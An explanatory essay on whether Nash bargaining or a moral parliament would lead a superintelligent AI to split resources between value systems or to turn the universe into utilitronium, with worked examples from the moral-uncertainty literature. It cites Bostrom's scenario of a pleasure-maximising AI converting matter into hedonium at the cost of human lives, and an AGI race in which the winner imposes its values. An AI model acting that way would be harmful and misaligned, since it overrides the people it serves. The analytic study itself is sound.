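# Bargaining and moral parliaments: would they lead a superintelligent AI to compromise or to utilitronium?

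## Why adding up values tends towards one extreme outcome

Bargaining and the moral parliament are two proposed methods for deciding what to do when value systems disagree. A value system here is any consistent ranking of outcomes, whether it comes from a moral theory such as utilitarianism or from what a person or group wants. Bargaining methods treat value systems as parties to a deal and work out what terms they would agree to. A moral parliament is an imagined assembly in which each value system has delegates in proportion to its weight, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Philosophers took up both methods to address how a person should act without knowing which moral theory is right. The methods are also relevant to a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, that has to act for people whose values conflict.

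The obvious alternative to bargaining or a parliament is to add up values. The decision-maker scores every outcome by each value system, multiplies each score by that system's weight, adds the results and picks the outcome with the highest total. That outcome is usually unremarkable when the decision-maker has modest powers, but one that can rearrange galaxies may get the highest total by turning everything within reach into a single thing. Bargaining and parliaments are attractive largely because they seem to lead to a mixture instead.

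### Utilitronium, and why values drift apart

The usual candidate for the single thing is utilitronium, matter arranged to produce as much utility, usually pleasure, per unit of resources as possible. When the utility is pleasure, it is also called hedonium, a word that EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained how an AI might arrive at it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reproduced on the quotation page *Hedonium*. An AI with pleasure as its final goal builds the best possible computing hardware and runs digital minds in states of euphoria. To save computation, it then removes memory, language and sensory perception if the pleasure does not depend on them. It might also make many minds share most of their machinery and replace frequently repeated calculations with lookup tables.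 The result could be little more than reward circuitry. Human brains use matter inefficiently by this standard, and Bostrom concludes that "a likely consequence is that we all die".

Some people think such a universe would be good. Others, according to the entry on hedonium at the discussion site LessWrong, find it unattractive and so deny that happiness is the only thing of value.

The dispute over what makes a life go well rarely matters in ordinary life. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure, and preference-satisfaction theories hold that it goes well to the extent that people get what they want. Both favour good health because it helps with almost everything else, though neither treats it as good in itself. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that this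 agreement will break down. Once people have about as much health and wealth as they can use, further effort goes into whatever each theory counts as good in itself. A life increasingly optimised for pleasure might end up as undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, so it would have very little value on a preference-satisfaction theory.

People who accept the same moral theory can diverge too. Forethought imagines two people who both end up as classical utilitarians. They could still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If only a narrow range of uses of matter comes close to the best, a small disagreement could lose each of them most of the value they hoped for. All of this is conceptual argument, since nobody has observed values being pursued at the limit of technology. But it needs only the modest premise that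 most of what people now agree on is useful for many ends.

Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, use "radical optimization" to mean completely rearranging something so that it scores as high as possible on a chosen criterion. The criterion could be pleasure, but it could also combine several values, such as happiness and biodiversity. Whether an optimised universe would be monotonous therefore depends on which values the criterion includes and how it combines them.

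### One unit of resources, two value systems

Suppose two value systems have a claim on all the resources an AI could ever reach, counted as one unit. The hedonist view ranks outcomes by how much utilitronium they contain, and the plural view by how much varied, recognisably human flourishing they contain. Let h be the share of resources that goes to utilitronium and x = 1 − h the share that goes to human flourishing. Each value system has a weight, which is the influence it is given and may reflect credence (degree of belief), number of adherents or power. The hedonist view has weight p and the plural view has weight 1 − p.

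Each value system also needs a utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number, higher for better. Suppose for now that both value systems are linear, so that twice the resources are always twice as good. The hedonist view then assigns the outcome a utility of a·h and the plural view assigns it b·(1 − h), where a and b are the value each view gets from the whole unit. The weighted sum is

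p·a·h + (1 − p)·b·(1 − h) = (1 − p)·b + h·[p·a − (1 − p)·b].

The bracket at the end does not contain h, so each extra bit of utilitronium changes the total by the same amount. The best choice is therefore h = 1 if the bracket is positive and h = 0 if it is negative. If p·a equals (1 − p)·b, every division does equally well, so the sum gives no reason to prefer an intermediate one. With more value systems, if all of them are linear and each values a different use of the same resources, the whole unit still goes to the one with the largest product of weight and value per unit.

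With a = b = 1, the plural view gets every galaxy if someone gives hedonism a weight of 0.49, and none if they give it 0.51.

And there is some reason to expect a to be much larger than b. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, list ways in which a digital mind could get far more well-being out of resources than a human can. Software copies in moments. It might run thousands of times faster than a brain, perhaps millions. Designers could leave out boredom and tolerance, the mechanisms that wear down human pleasures. At one point they consider the possibility that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which comes to 120 times as much life. If that ratio carried over to the example, with a = 120 and b = 1, the tipping point would be a hedonist weight of 1/121. A credence of one per cent in the hedonist view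 would be enough to hand it the universe. (A plural view that welcomes digital people would share in some of these savings, so the real gap could be smaller. It could not share in the savings that come from deleting memory and language.)

Comparing a with b requires a common scale, but a utility function built from choices has no natural unit, because multiplying all its numbers by ten doesn't change which option ranks highest. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi supports adding up utilities under certain assumptions but doesn't determine the weights. Somebody therefore has to choose the scale before "120 times as much" means anything, and that choice can decide which view wins. For linear views, though, the sum is highest at one end or the other on any scale, except in a tie.

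Adding up values can also lead to extremes in human decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a donor, James, who has a fixed budget and cannot decide how much animal suffering matters relative to human poverty. Many people in his position want to split the money. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is the weighted sum applied to moral theories, with credences as weights. If both theories are linear in money, then under MEC James should give the entire budget to one cause, unless the two causes tie, in which case any division is equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not consider this decisive against MEC, since they leave open that James's values are not really linear or that his urge to split is a mistake.

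Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, explain this tendency by plotting each available outcome as a point on a graph, with one theory's value on each axis. The Pareto frontier consists of the outcomes that can't be made better on one theory without being made worse on the other. Under MEC, points with equal totals lie on a straight line, and the best option is where the line with the highest total touches the frontier. If the frontier bulges outward, that point can be somewhere in the middle. If the frontier is straight, as in the running example, the best option is at one end, unless the line and the frontier have the same slope, in which case every point on the frontier is equally good. Every value of h from 0 to 1 lies on that frontier, so ruling out wasteful outcomes doesn't narrow the choice.

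So the corner result depends on linearity, and adding up values can still lead to a compromise in two ways. First, a value system may be satiable, meaning that a small share of resources achieves most of its possible value and more adds little. Suppose the plural view reaches its full value of 1 with a hundredth of the unit and gains nothing beyond that. With equal weights and a = 1, maximising the sum reserves exactly that hundredth for the plural view, because doing so lowers the hedonist view's value by 0.01 and raises the plural view's by 1. If a is set back to 120, the hedonist loss becomes 1.2, which exceeds the plural gain of 1, so nothing is reserved. Second, there may be a hybrid good, a use of resources that scores nearly as high on both views as each view's own favourite. If a hybrid scores 0.7 on each view, while each pure use scores 1 on its own view and 0 on the other, the hybrid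 has the highest sum for any p between 0.3 and 0.7. This is a compromise, although the whole unit still goes to one use.

It is unclear how often values are linear. Most human wants are not, since a second galaxy to live in would add little to anyone's life. Forethought takes linear values seriously because they matter more as people get richer. Once people are millions of times richer, the wants that are easy to satisfy will soon be met, and further resources will go to wants that are satisfied slowly or never. These wants need not be noble, and some people might simply like to collect galaxies.

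### Two uses of bargaining

Newberry and Ord trace the moral parliament, which replaces the sum with negotiation, to a suggestion that Bostrom made in 2006 and then developed with the philosopher Toby Ord. It was first published in a short blog post, Bostrom (2009), *Moral uncertainty*, where he called it "a kind of metaphor" and admitted that it was under-determined. He imagined a person with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism. The parliament would mostly serve egoism, but the utilitarian delegates could trade away their influence elsewhere to win what they cared about most. The person might end up living selfishly while donating part of their income to research on existential risks. Bostrom liked the model because it avoids the extremism of letting one favourite theory decide everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt circulated a formal bargaining model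 in 2019 and tentatively concluded that at least one version of MEC is better than bargaining. The *Journal of Moral Philosophy* published their paper as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Newberry and Ord's 2021 report was the first formal statement of the parliament itself.

All of this work concerns one person who is uncertain which moral theory is right. The parties are moral theories, weighted by that person's credence in each, and the bargaining is metaphorical. A theory can't leave the negotiation or suffer from losing it. When an AI acts for humanity, however, the parties are people or groups of people. They can refuse a deal, they may have armies, and they have grounds for complaint if someone overrides them.

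The two uses are easy to confuse because they share the same mathematics, but the reasons for compromise differ. A person who overrules their own 40 per cent doubt may be making a mistake, but a ruler who overrules 40 per cent of the population also imposes a decision on those people. The weights also come from different sources. Shulman and Bostrom consider setting them by hypothetical bargaining among the parties, which would stop extremely efficient minds from outweighing everyone else, but they worry that this comes very close to "might makes right". That worry has no obvious counterpart within one person, where a theory's bargaining power is just its credence. Forethought adds that a procedure good at giving everyone what they want may be bad at pooling everyone's best guesses about what is right.

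An AI might have to do both at once, since the people it serves are also unsure. In the running example, p can be either a credence or a headcount, and an argument that works when p is a credence needs checking before anyone applies it when p is a headcount.

### Three things "compromise" can mean

People who say that an AI should compromise between the hedonist and the plural view may mean that each view gets a share of the resources. They may mean that each gets enough to be nearly satisfied, however small a share that takes. Or they may mean that each gets a chance of having its way. With equal weights, the three come out like this:

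| Meaning | Outcome | Hedonist view (linear) | Plural view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share for each | h = 0.5 | Half its maximum | Half its maximum if linear, all of it if satiable |
| A satisfied minimum for each | h = 0.99 | 99% of its maximum | 1% of its maximum if linear, all of it if satiable |
| A chance for each | A coin toss between h = 1 and h = 0 | Everything or nothing | Everything or nothing |

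The satiable plural view in the table is the one from before, which needs only a hundredth of the unit.

Bostrom's proposal in *Superintelligence* sets aside a minimum for other values. It would keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals and turn the rest of the accessible universe, a hundred billion galaxies, into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce pleasure. Baum and Owe generalise the idea by preserving Earth and some region around it while optimising the rest, and they note that neither side would have to give up much. This looks like a very good deal for a view that values several things but needs only a limited amount of each.

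Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, asks why a hedonist would accept the preserve. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so the other galaxies are irrelevant. There, the preserve might mean 10^24 thriving beings instead of 10^45 even happier ones. He suggests that being a tiny fraction of the total doesn't excuse this loss, just as the billions of people left alive wouldn't excuse a murder. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve but disputes the claim that it is consistent with placing great weight on morality. On a strictly linear hedonist view, he seems to be right. A hedonist with that view could accept the preserve as part of a deal to avoid losing more, but would have no reason to offer it without getting something in return.

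Before the coin is tossed, two linear views each value a coin toss for the whole universe the same as an even split, because a 50 per cent chance of all the resources has the same expected value as half of them for certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, ranks the two equally for the same reason. The coin toss can still look like a cheat, because it leaves the universe all one thing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a charitable budget would be just as happy to toss a coin for all of it. If they are right, anyone who prefers the divided universe to the coin toss is relying on a preference that is not part of either linear view.

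## How Nash bargaining divides resources between value systems

Nash bargaining replaces the weighted sum of utilities with a weighted product of gains. When the hedonist and plural views both value resources linearly, each gets a share equal to its weight, regardless of the units used to measure utility. But the same rule ranks a lottery for the whole universe as high as dividing it.

### Nash's problem and his four conditions

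The mathematician John Nash proposed the rule in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He considered two people who can benefit from cooperating in more than one way, and asked how much each should expect to gain. He assumed that they are highly rational, equally good at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He also assumed that neither can affect the other without the other's consent, which rules out threats.

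Nash's bargaining theory included lotteries from the start. Each party's utility function covers them as well as guaranteed outcomes. In Nash's example, a coin toss between a Buick and a Cadillac has a utility halfway between those of the two cars. He plotted every available deal as a point on a graph, with one party's utility on each axis and no deal at zero. He took these points to form a convex set, because the parties can agree to a lottery between any two deals. Such lotteries let them reach every point on the straight line between the two deals, so the whole line lies inside the set.

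Four conditions then determine the deal. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, apply them to moral theories, and they carry over to value systems in general:

- Pareto efficiency: the parties don't settle on a deal if another one would be better for one of them and no worse for the other. In the running example, no resources lie idle while either view has a use for them.
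- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both sides gain equally. Hedonism gets no bonus for being hedonism.
- Independence of utility scale: multiplying all of one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the deal. A value system can't get more by counting its value in smaller units.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose a certain deal from a long list, they would still choose it after someone crossed other deals off the list. If the two views settle on h = 0.5, it makes no difference if h above 0.6 turns out to be physically impossible.

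The last condition is the most disputed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention an old objection, that the best result a party could get affects what it can reasonably aspire to. A hedonist view that could never have had more than 60 per cent of the universe might then deserve less than one that could have had all of it. They accept that the condition can be questioned, but find a weaker version compelling, in which the only deals crossed off are worse for everybody than some other deal.

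Nash proved that the only rule meeting all four conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains. The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that this deal gives each party 1. No available deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and the deal at (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set whose edge is the line where utilities add up to 2. If that whole set were available, symmetry and efficiency would require choosing (1, 1). Removing the extra deals doesn't change the choice, so (1, 1) is also the answer to the original problem.

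Efficiency doesn't have to be a separate condition. In *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, Roth (1977) showed that individual rationality can replace it. Individual rationality roughly means that the deal must leave both parties better off than no deal. Suppose two equally placed linear views each got a third of the universe and the last third sat idle. If the idle third disappeared, independence of irrelevant alternatives would require them to keep what they had, leaving nothing idle. But the smaller universe is a scaled-down copy of the original, so independence of scale would require them to leave a third of it idle too. These requirements contradict each other, so the original division can't satisfy both conditions.

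Nash's barter example shows how maximizing the product of two people's gains differs from maximizing the sum. In the deal with the highest product, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, for a sum of 18 and a product of 56. If he hands it over, he gains 12 and Jack 5, so the sum falls to 17 but the product rises to 60. Giving up the ball reduces Bill's gain by a seventh and increases Jack's by a quarter. Whether the product rises depends on these proportions, which stay the same whatever units each man uses.

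Another argument for the rule applies when the parties are people. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that several models of bargaining as a process over time approach Nash's solution in the limit. Moral theories in one person's head don't go through such a process, so for them the case for the rule has to rest on the four conditions or on how sensible its recommendations turn out to be.

### The weighted rule and the running example

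Symmetry suits two people of equal standing, but not a person who is 90 per cent sure of one theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore use a weighted version of the rule, which chooses the outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂.

Here u₁ is the first value system's utility from the outcome, d₁ is its utility if the parties reach no agreement (the disagreement point), and p₁ is its weight. Each additional value system adds another factor. Splitting a value system into two identical copies that share its weight doesn't change the result, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

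The logarithm of a number rises whenever the number does, so the same outcome also maximises

p₁·log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂·log(u₂ − d₂).

Nash bargaining also maximizes a weighted sum, but of the logarithms of gains. Doubling a gain from 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much to its logarithm as doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8. As a gain approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the rule will not leave any value system without a gain if some outcome benefits them all.

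Now suppose that both views would get nothing if they failed to agree, so that both disagreement utilities are zero. (Other disagreement points are possible and can change the answer.) The hedonist view gains a·h and the plural view gains b·(1 − h). The weighted sum of logarithms is

p·log h + (1 − p)·log(1 − h) + [p·log a + (1 − p)·log b].

The bracket does not contain h, so it has no effect on the choice. With natural logarithms, the rest has a slope of

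p/h − (1 − p)/(1 − h),

which is positive when h is below p, zero when h = p and negative above that. The best division is therefore h = p. With three or more linear views that want different uses of the resources, the same calculation gives each of them a share equal to its weight.

So a hedonist view with 10 per cent of the weight gets 10 per cent of the universe, or ten billion of Bostrom's hundred billion galaxies. If it got slightly more, the percentage increase in its gain would be nine times the percentage decrease in the plural view's. But the plural view has nine times the weight, so the two effects cancel.

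| Hedonist weight p | h under the weighted sum, a = b = 1 | h under the weighted sum, a = 120, b = 1 | h under Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |

### Why the rule needs no exchange rate

The two weighted-sum columns differ because the sum depends on the scale chosen for a and b. Under Nash bargaining, changing a or b multiplies the product by the same number for every division, so the same division remains best. Kaczmarek and colleagues show this in a worked example by multiplying one theory's values by ten. Adding a constant to a theory's values also makes no difference, because subtracting the disagreement utility cancels it.

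This is an advantage if no exchange rate exists. Kaczmarek and colleagues compare absolutist deontology, which divides acts into the permitted and the forbidden, with scalar utilitarianism, which only ranks outcomes as better or worse. It is hard to see what would make a unit of one equal to a unit of the other. However, the rule applies only to theories that rank lotteries consistently enough to have a utility function.

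The drawback is that Nash bargaining ignores differences in stakes that may seem important. In the slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves considers someone who is 90 per cent confident that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10 per cent confident that it is seriously wrong. MEC would probably favour refraining, whereas Nash bargaining recommends a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of eating meat. With only two options, the result depends only on the weights and the disagreement point. This may appeal to someone who worries that utilitronium's efficiency will outweigh every other value, but anyone who thinks that bliss really is 120 times as valuable will object that the rule discards information.

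Greaves also points out that if all outcomes are equally good according to one theory, its gain is always zero, which makes the whole product zero. A one per cent credence in the view that nothing matters would therefore make every division of the universe tie. The obvious fix is to leave such theories out. The problem hardly arises among people, since someone who doesn't care how things turn out has no reason to bargain.

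### A divided universe or a lottery

The random dictator point is the lottery in which each value system gets its favourite outcome with a probability equal to its weight. Each linear view values this lottery as much as a sure split in proportion to the weights. With p = 0.1, both are worth 0.1·a to the hedonist view and 0.9·b to the plural view. The lottery and the split are at the same point on Nash's graph, and Nash treated all deals at the same point as equivalent. He remarked that a fair bargain might leave only one party better off, because the parties might agree to let chance decide who gains.

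The tie extends to every lottery with the same expected share. A 20 per cent chance of half the universe ranks equal to a guaranteed tenth. A separate draw for each of a hundred billion galaxies, with a 10 per cent chance of utilitronium each time, also ranks equal. Hardly anyone would mind that lottery, because the result would almost certainly be within a few millionths of an exact 10–90 split. A single draw for everything is far riskier, but the rule ranks it just as high. Nash bargaining between linear views fixes each view's expected share but puts no limit on the risk.

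The rule alone allows a probability p that the universe will contain only utilitronium. With equal weights, that probability is 50 per cent. If Bostrom is right about what hedonium would mean for humans, people would be accepting the same probability that everyone dies.

### Splitting the pot

James, the donor who cannot decide how much animal suffering matters relative to human poverty, comes from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example "Splitting the pot". Unlike MEC, Nash bargaining seems to support splitting his budget. If the disagreement point gives each theory its worst available result, and both theories are linear in money, he should divide the budget in proportion to his credences. But under the same rule, it would be just as good for him to toss a suitably weighted coin and send all the money to one cause.

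Greaves and Cotton-Barratt trace both results to what they call moral risk aversion. Because the logarithm flattens out as gains grow, the rule penalises an option that does very well on one theory and badly on another. It applies this penalty only after averaging over ordinary chance within each theory. They illustrate the difference with two acts, two equally likely states of the world and two theories with equal credence:

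| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 2 on theory 1, 1 on theory 2 | 1 on theory 1, 2 on theory 2 |
| Act B | 2 on theory 1, 1 on theory 2 | 2 on theory 1, 1 on theory 2 |

Each act gives a value of 2 in two of the four equally likely combinations of state and theory, and a value of 1 in the other two. MEC ranks the acts equally, provided the two theories share a scale. With a disagreement point of zero, Nash bargaining selects act A because its expected value is 1.5 under each theory. The weighted products are 1.5 for A and about 1.41 for B (the paper gives their base-2 logarithms, about 0.58 and 0.5). Yet in either state of the world, both acts give one theory 2 and the other 1. The only difference is that under act A, chance determines which theory does better.

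Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this kind of risk aversion "at best dubious". A cautious person presumably wants an act that no plausible theory condemns, but the rule rates an act just as highly when every theory regards it as a gamble between a superb result and a terrible one, so long as the averages are the same. They think MEC handles James better, since his urge to split may reflect values that aren't linear or may be a mistake. In the 2019 draft they counted this as a reason to prefer MEC, but in the published version they leave open whether bargaining or the best version of MEC is better.

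Their argument depends on what the urge to split is evidence of. Greaves adds that people feel the same urge when they are unsure only about facts, such as which of two charities is more effective. Nash bargaining recommends no split in that case, because only one moral theory is involved, so the urge may have little to do with morality. Harry Lloyd, who co-wrote the 2025 bargaining paper, considers this kind of worry in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a 2022 Happier Lives Institute working paper. He grants that some splitting is plainly a bias. For example, investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their money in bonds, while those offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths in stocks. But he reports that his intuition in favour of a proportional split between moral theories survives reflection much better than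 any such intuition about facts. He is also less sure than Greaves and Cotton-Barratt that ranking the lottery equally is implausible.

These reported intuitions are about donations, and people may react differently when the whole universe is at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider defending randomisation on the grounds that if every donor in James's position tossed a coin, the total would almost certainly be divided anyway. They set this defence aside because it would use an answer about moral uncertainty to help solve a coordination problem, and they would rather settle moral uncertainty in the abstract first. The defence also wouldn't apply to an AI that makes a single draw for the whole universe, because there would be no other draws to even out the result.

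### What could favour a real split

One remedy, which takes nothing from either linear view, is to break ties by choosing the option that leaves least to chance. But this works only when Nash bargaining ranks options exactly equally. Suppose that dividing the universe wastes a fifth of it, perhaps because each side has to guard its part. With equal weights, an even split gives each view 40 per cent of its maximum, while a coin toss for the whole universe gives each an expected 50 per cent. Nash bargaining then favours the coin toss because it has the larger product, so there is no tie to break.

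A ban on lotteries would prevent the toss, but it would leave both views with 40 per cent when both prefer the gamble, which violates Nash's efficiency condition. The ban would also be hard to define. Every plan for the universe has uncertain results, so the ban would have to distinguish chance that the AI introduces on purpose from chance that it can't avoid. It would also forbid the galaxy-by-galaxy lottery, which is practically a split.

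Indivisible choices create a further difficulty. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss someone who can push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and who has 10 per cent credence in a theory that favours pushing. The act can't be divided in proportion to credence, so one version of their proposal recommends a 10 per cent chance of pushing. One of the three authors finds randomising in such cases plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to let the theories bargain as if a lottery would follow, then choose the option that would have been most likely. This avoids the lottery, but if the fate of the universe were an indivisible choice between two pure outcomes, a view with 51 per cent of the weight would get everything.

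One could instead judge the final results as well as the prospects, by working out the product of gains separately for each way things might turn out and then averaging. An even split scores 0.5 for certain. The coin toss scores 0, because one view ends up with nothing whichever way the coin lands. The galaxy-by-galaxy lottery scores almost exactly 0.5, so this approach forbids only the lotteries that people are likely to object to. But in the wasteful universe it also chooses the split, against the wishes of both views. A compromise is to average the score for results with the score for prospects, and the toss then wins only if prospects count for more than 80 per cent. (Averaging logarithms would be worse. Any chance, however small, of one view ending up with nothing would give a plan a score of minus infinity, and perhaps no real plan avoids that.)

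It is also unclear where a concern for a mixed outcome would come from, since neither linear view values mixture itself. If the AI's designers do, they have added a value of their own to the procedure without giving it a weight or including it in the bargaining. It might be more honest to represent a preference for variety as a third value system, though it would then get only what its weight could secure.

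Kaczmarek and colleagues reach a split differently, with their Moral Marketplace Theory. Each moral theory starts with a share of the resources equal to its credence, which it can spend as it likes or trade with the others. The disagreement point is this initial division instead of zero, and the Nash product needs no exponents because the credences already set the shares. Two linear theories that want different things have nothing to trade, and a lottery for the whole would not improve on what they have, so they keep their shares. But the proportional division is now an assumption, whereas before it followed from the bargaining rule. Starting with shares doesn't exclude lotteries either, because in the wasteful universe both theories would gladly stake theirs on a coin toss.

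People have a practical reason to prefer a split to a lottery for the whole universe. The loser of a lottery would have a strong reason to fight the result, while people who each hold a share could lose it by fighting. That reason for a split would disappear if an AI were strong enough to enforce the lottery's result, as an AI that could turn the universe into utilitronium would be.

These additions are unnecessary if the plural view isn't linear in resources. Someone who thinks losing everything is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth has diminishing returns to resources, and would turn down a gamble that a linear view would accept. Nash bargaining then ranks some sure division above the all-or-nothing lottery, but the plural view's share may no longer equal its weight.

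## How the shape of each value system changes its share

Under Nash bargaining, a value system's share depends on its weight and on how quickly extra resources stop adding to its value. If the plural view needs only a little, it gets only a little, and nearly everything else becomes utilitronium. Both views may then be almost completely satisfied.

The calculations below assume, as before, that both views get nothing if they fail to agree. They also keep the hedonist view linear, except where noted.

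### A plural view that needs little

The satiable plural view is fully satisfied by 1 per cent of the unit. Giving it more would not increase its gain but would reduce the hedonist view's, so the result is 99 per cent utilitronium even if the hedonist view has only 10 per cent of the weight. The satiable view's weight affects the result only if it is below 1 per cent, in which case the view's share equals its weight.

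A sudden stop at one per cent is artificial, so suppose instead that the plural view's utility is

ln(1 + kx) / ln(1 + k), with k = 1,000,000.

This function rises from 0 to 1 and never levels off. A thousandth of the universe gives half of the maximum utility, a hundredth gives two-thirds and a tenth gives five-sixths. Because Nash's utilities also describe attitudes to gambles, someone with this function would be as happy with a guaranteed thousandth of the universe as with a coin toss between all of it and nothing.

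With equal weights, the best division maximises (1 − x)·ln(1 + kx). The slope is zero when

(1 + kx)·[ln(1 + kx) + 1] = 1 + k,

which gives x ≈ 0.081. The plural view gets about 8 per cent of the resources and 82 per cent of its maximum utility, and the hedonist view gets about 92 per cent of both. Increasing the plural view's share by a tenth would raise its utility by less than one per cent and lower the hedonist view's by slightly more.

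| Plural view's weight | Its share if linear | Its share if logarithmic | Its share if satiable at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 41% (94% of its maximum utility) | 1% (all of its maximum utility) |
| 0.5 | 50% | 8% (82%) | 1% (all) |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.2% (68%) | 1% (all) |

Curvature sometimes has exactly the same effect as a lower weight. If the plural view's utility is the square root of its share, its factor in the Nash product is (x^½)^(1 − p) = x^((1 − p)/2), so the square root halves the exponent. With equal weights, this view gets a third of the universe, the same share a linear view would get with half the hedonist view's weight.

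So an outcome can satisfy everyone and still be mostly utilitronium by mass. It may seem unfair that a view with 90 per cent of the weight gets one per cent of the resources, but a truly satiable view has lost nothing that it values. Anyone who still objects must think that resources should follow weight regardless of what people would do with them. (The rule also gives a view's supporters a reason to hide how little they need.)

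### When one per cent is almost enough

These results depend on the plural view really not caring about the other 99 per cent. Forethought models a rich person's preferences as a sum of two parts, a self-interested part with diminishing returns and an altruistic part that is linear. The plural view could have a similar shape. Suppose that a fraction w of its value rises in proportion to its share of the whole unit, and that the first hundredth supplies the rest. Above one per cent, its utility is then 1 − w + w·x, and the Nash solution gives the hedonist view

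h = p/w,

up to a limit of 0.99.

With equal weights, the plural view gains extra resources only if the linear part makes up more than half of its value, because the value it has already secured makes any further gain proportionally smaller. But if the hedonist view has only 10 per cent of the weight, a linear part of one-fifth is enough to cut utilitronium from 99 per cent of the universe to 50 per cent. The table's result that a 10 per cent minority gets nearly everything is therefore the one most sensitive to the size of the linear part.

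The same formula applies to people who dislike utilitronium. In the running example, whatever doesn't become utilitronium goes to human flourishing, so losing value in proportion to h is equivalent to gaining it in proportion to x. Someone who needs only one planet to live well but would be horrified by a billion galaxies of undifferentiated bliss is therefore not satiable in the relevant sense.

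There may also be other linear views. Suppose a satiable view has 90 per cent of the weight, the hedonist view has 6 per cent, and people who want endless shrines to themselves have 4 per cent. The satiable view gets its hundredth of the universe and has no effect on how the other two divide the rest. They divide it in proportion to their weights, so utilitronium gets about 59 per cent of the universe and shrines about 40 per cent.

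It therefore matters how common each linear view is among people with linear preferences, rather than among people in general. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the general population. If the same were true of hedonists, one per cent of the population could end up with about a tenth of the universe. But Forethought adds that reflecting with the help of AI may give many more people linear preferences.

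### Hybrid goods

A hybrid good lets two views use the same resources. Forethought gives the example of hedonists who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom. They could agree to create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that if the disagreement point gives both views zero, Nash bargaining chooses a hybrid worth 0.7 to each view for any weight between 0.3 and 0.7, as the weighted sum does. Within this range, the hybrid beats every lottery and each pure use.

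Outside that range, the hybrid gets only part of the resources. With a hedonist weight of 0.9 and two linear views, the Nash solution devotes two-thirds of the universe to pure utilitronium and one-third to the hybrid. Here the hybrid benefits only the plural view, which has less weight. The hedonist view gets 90 per cent of its maximum with or without the hybrid, while the plural view gets 23 per cent instead of 10.

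When two linear views have equal weight, an even split gives each of them half of its maximum value. A hybrid is better than the split for both only if it provides more than half of the maximum by each view's measure.

### Gains from trade

Hybrids are one way for both sides to do better by agreeing than by fighting over everything. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, sets out the general case in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. He imagines two groups racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, after which the winner can impose its values on everything within reach. Deep ecologists want to preserve natural ecosystems, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each group values winning at 100 and losing at 0 and has an even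 chance of winning, so each can expect 50 from fighting.

But the ecologists may care more about species diversity and large, majestic animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could propose removing 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, while keeping some of every species and adding robotic or simulated animals that don't suffer. If the ecologists think this is 60 per cent as good as winning, both groups are certain to get 60 per cent of what winning would give them.

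Tomasik measures each side's gain relative to what it could expect from fighting, so a group's power affects the deal through the disagreement point rather than through an exponent. In another example, the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning. If the welfarists get A, the most the ecologists can get is 100 − A²/100. The Nash solution gives the welfarists close to 34 and the ecologists close to 88. Both do better than the 20 and 80 they could expect from a fight, and the weaker group gains more.

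Ord's *Moral Trade* defines moral trade as an exchange that leaves both parties thinking that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. In Forethought's example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about littering. Bob starts recycling and, in return, Annie stops littering, without either having to be persuaded of the other's view.

These gains disappear if the two sides want completely different things and value resources linearly. Tomasik's example is a paperclip maximiser with twice the power of a staple maximiser. Both are indifferent between a guaranteed two-to-one split of the resources and a fight for all of them that the paperclip maximiser has a two-thirds chance of winning.

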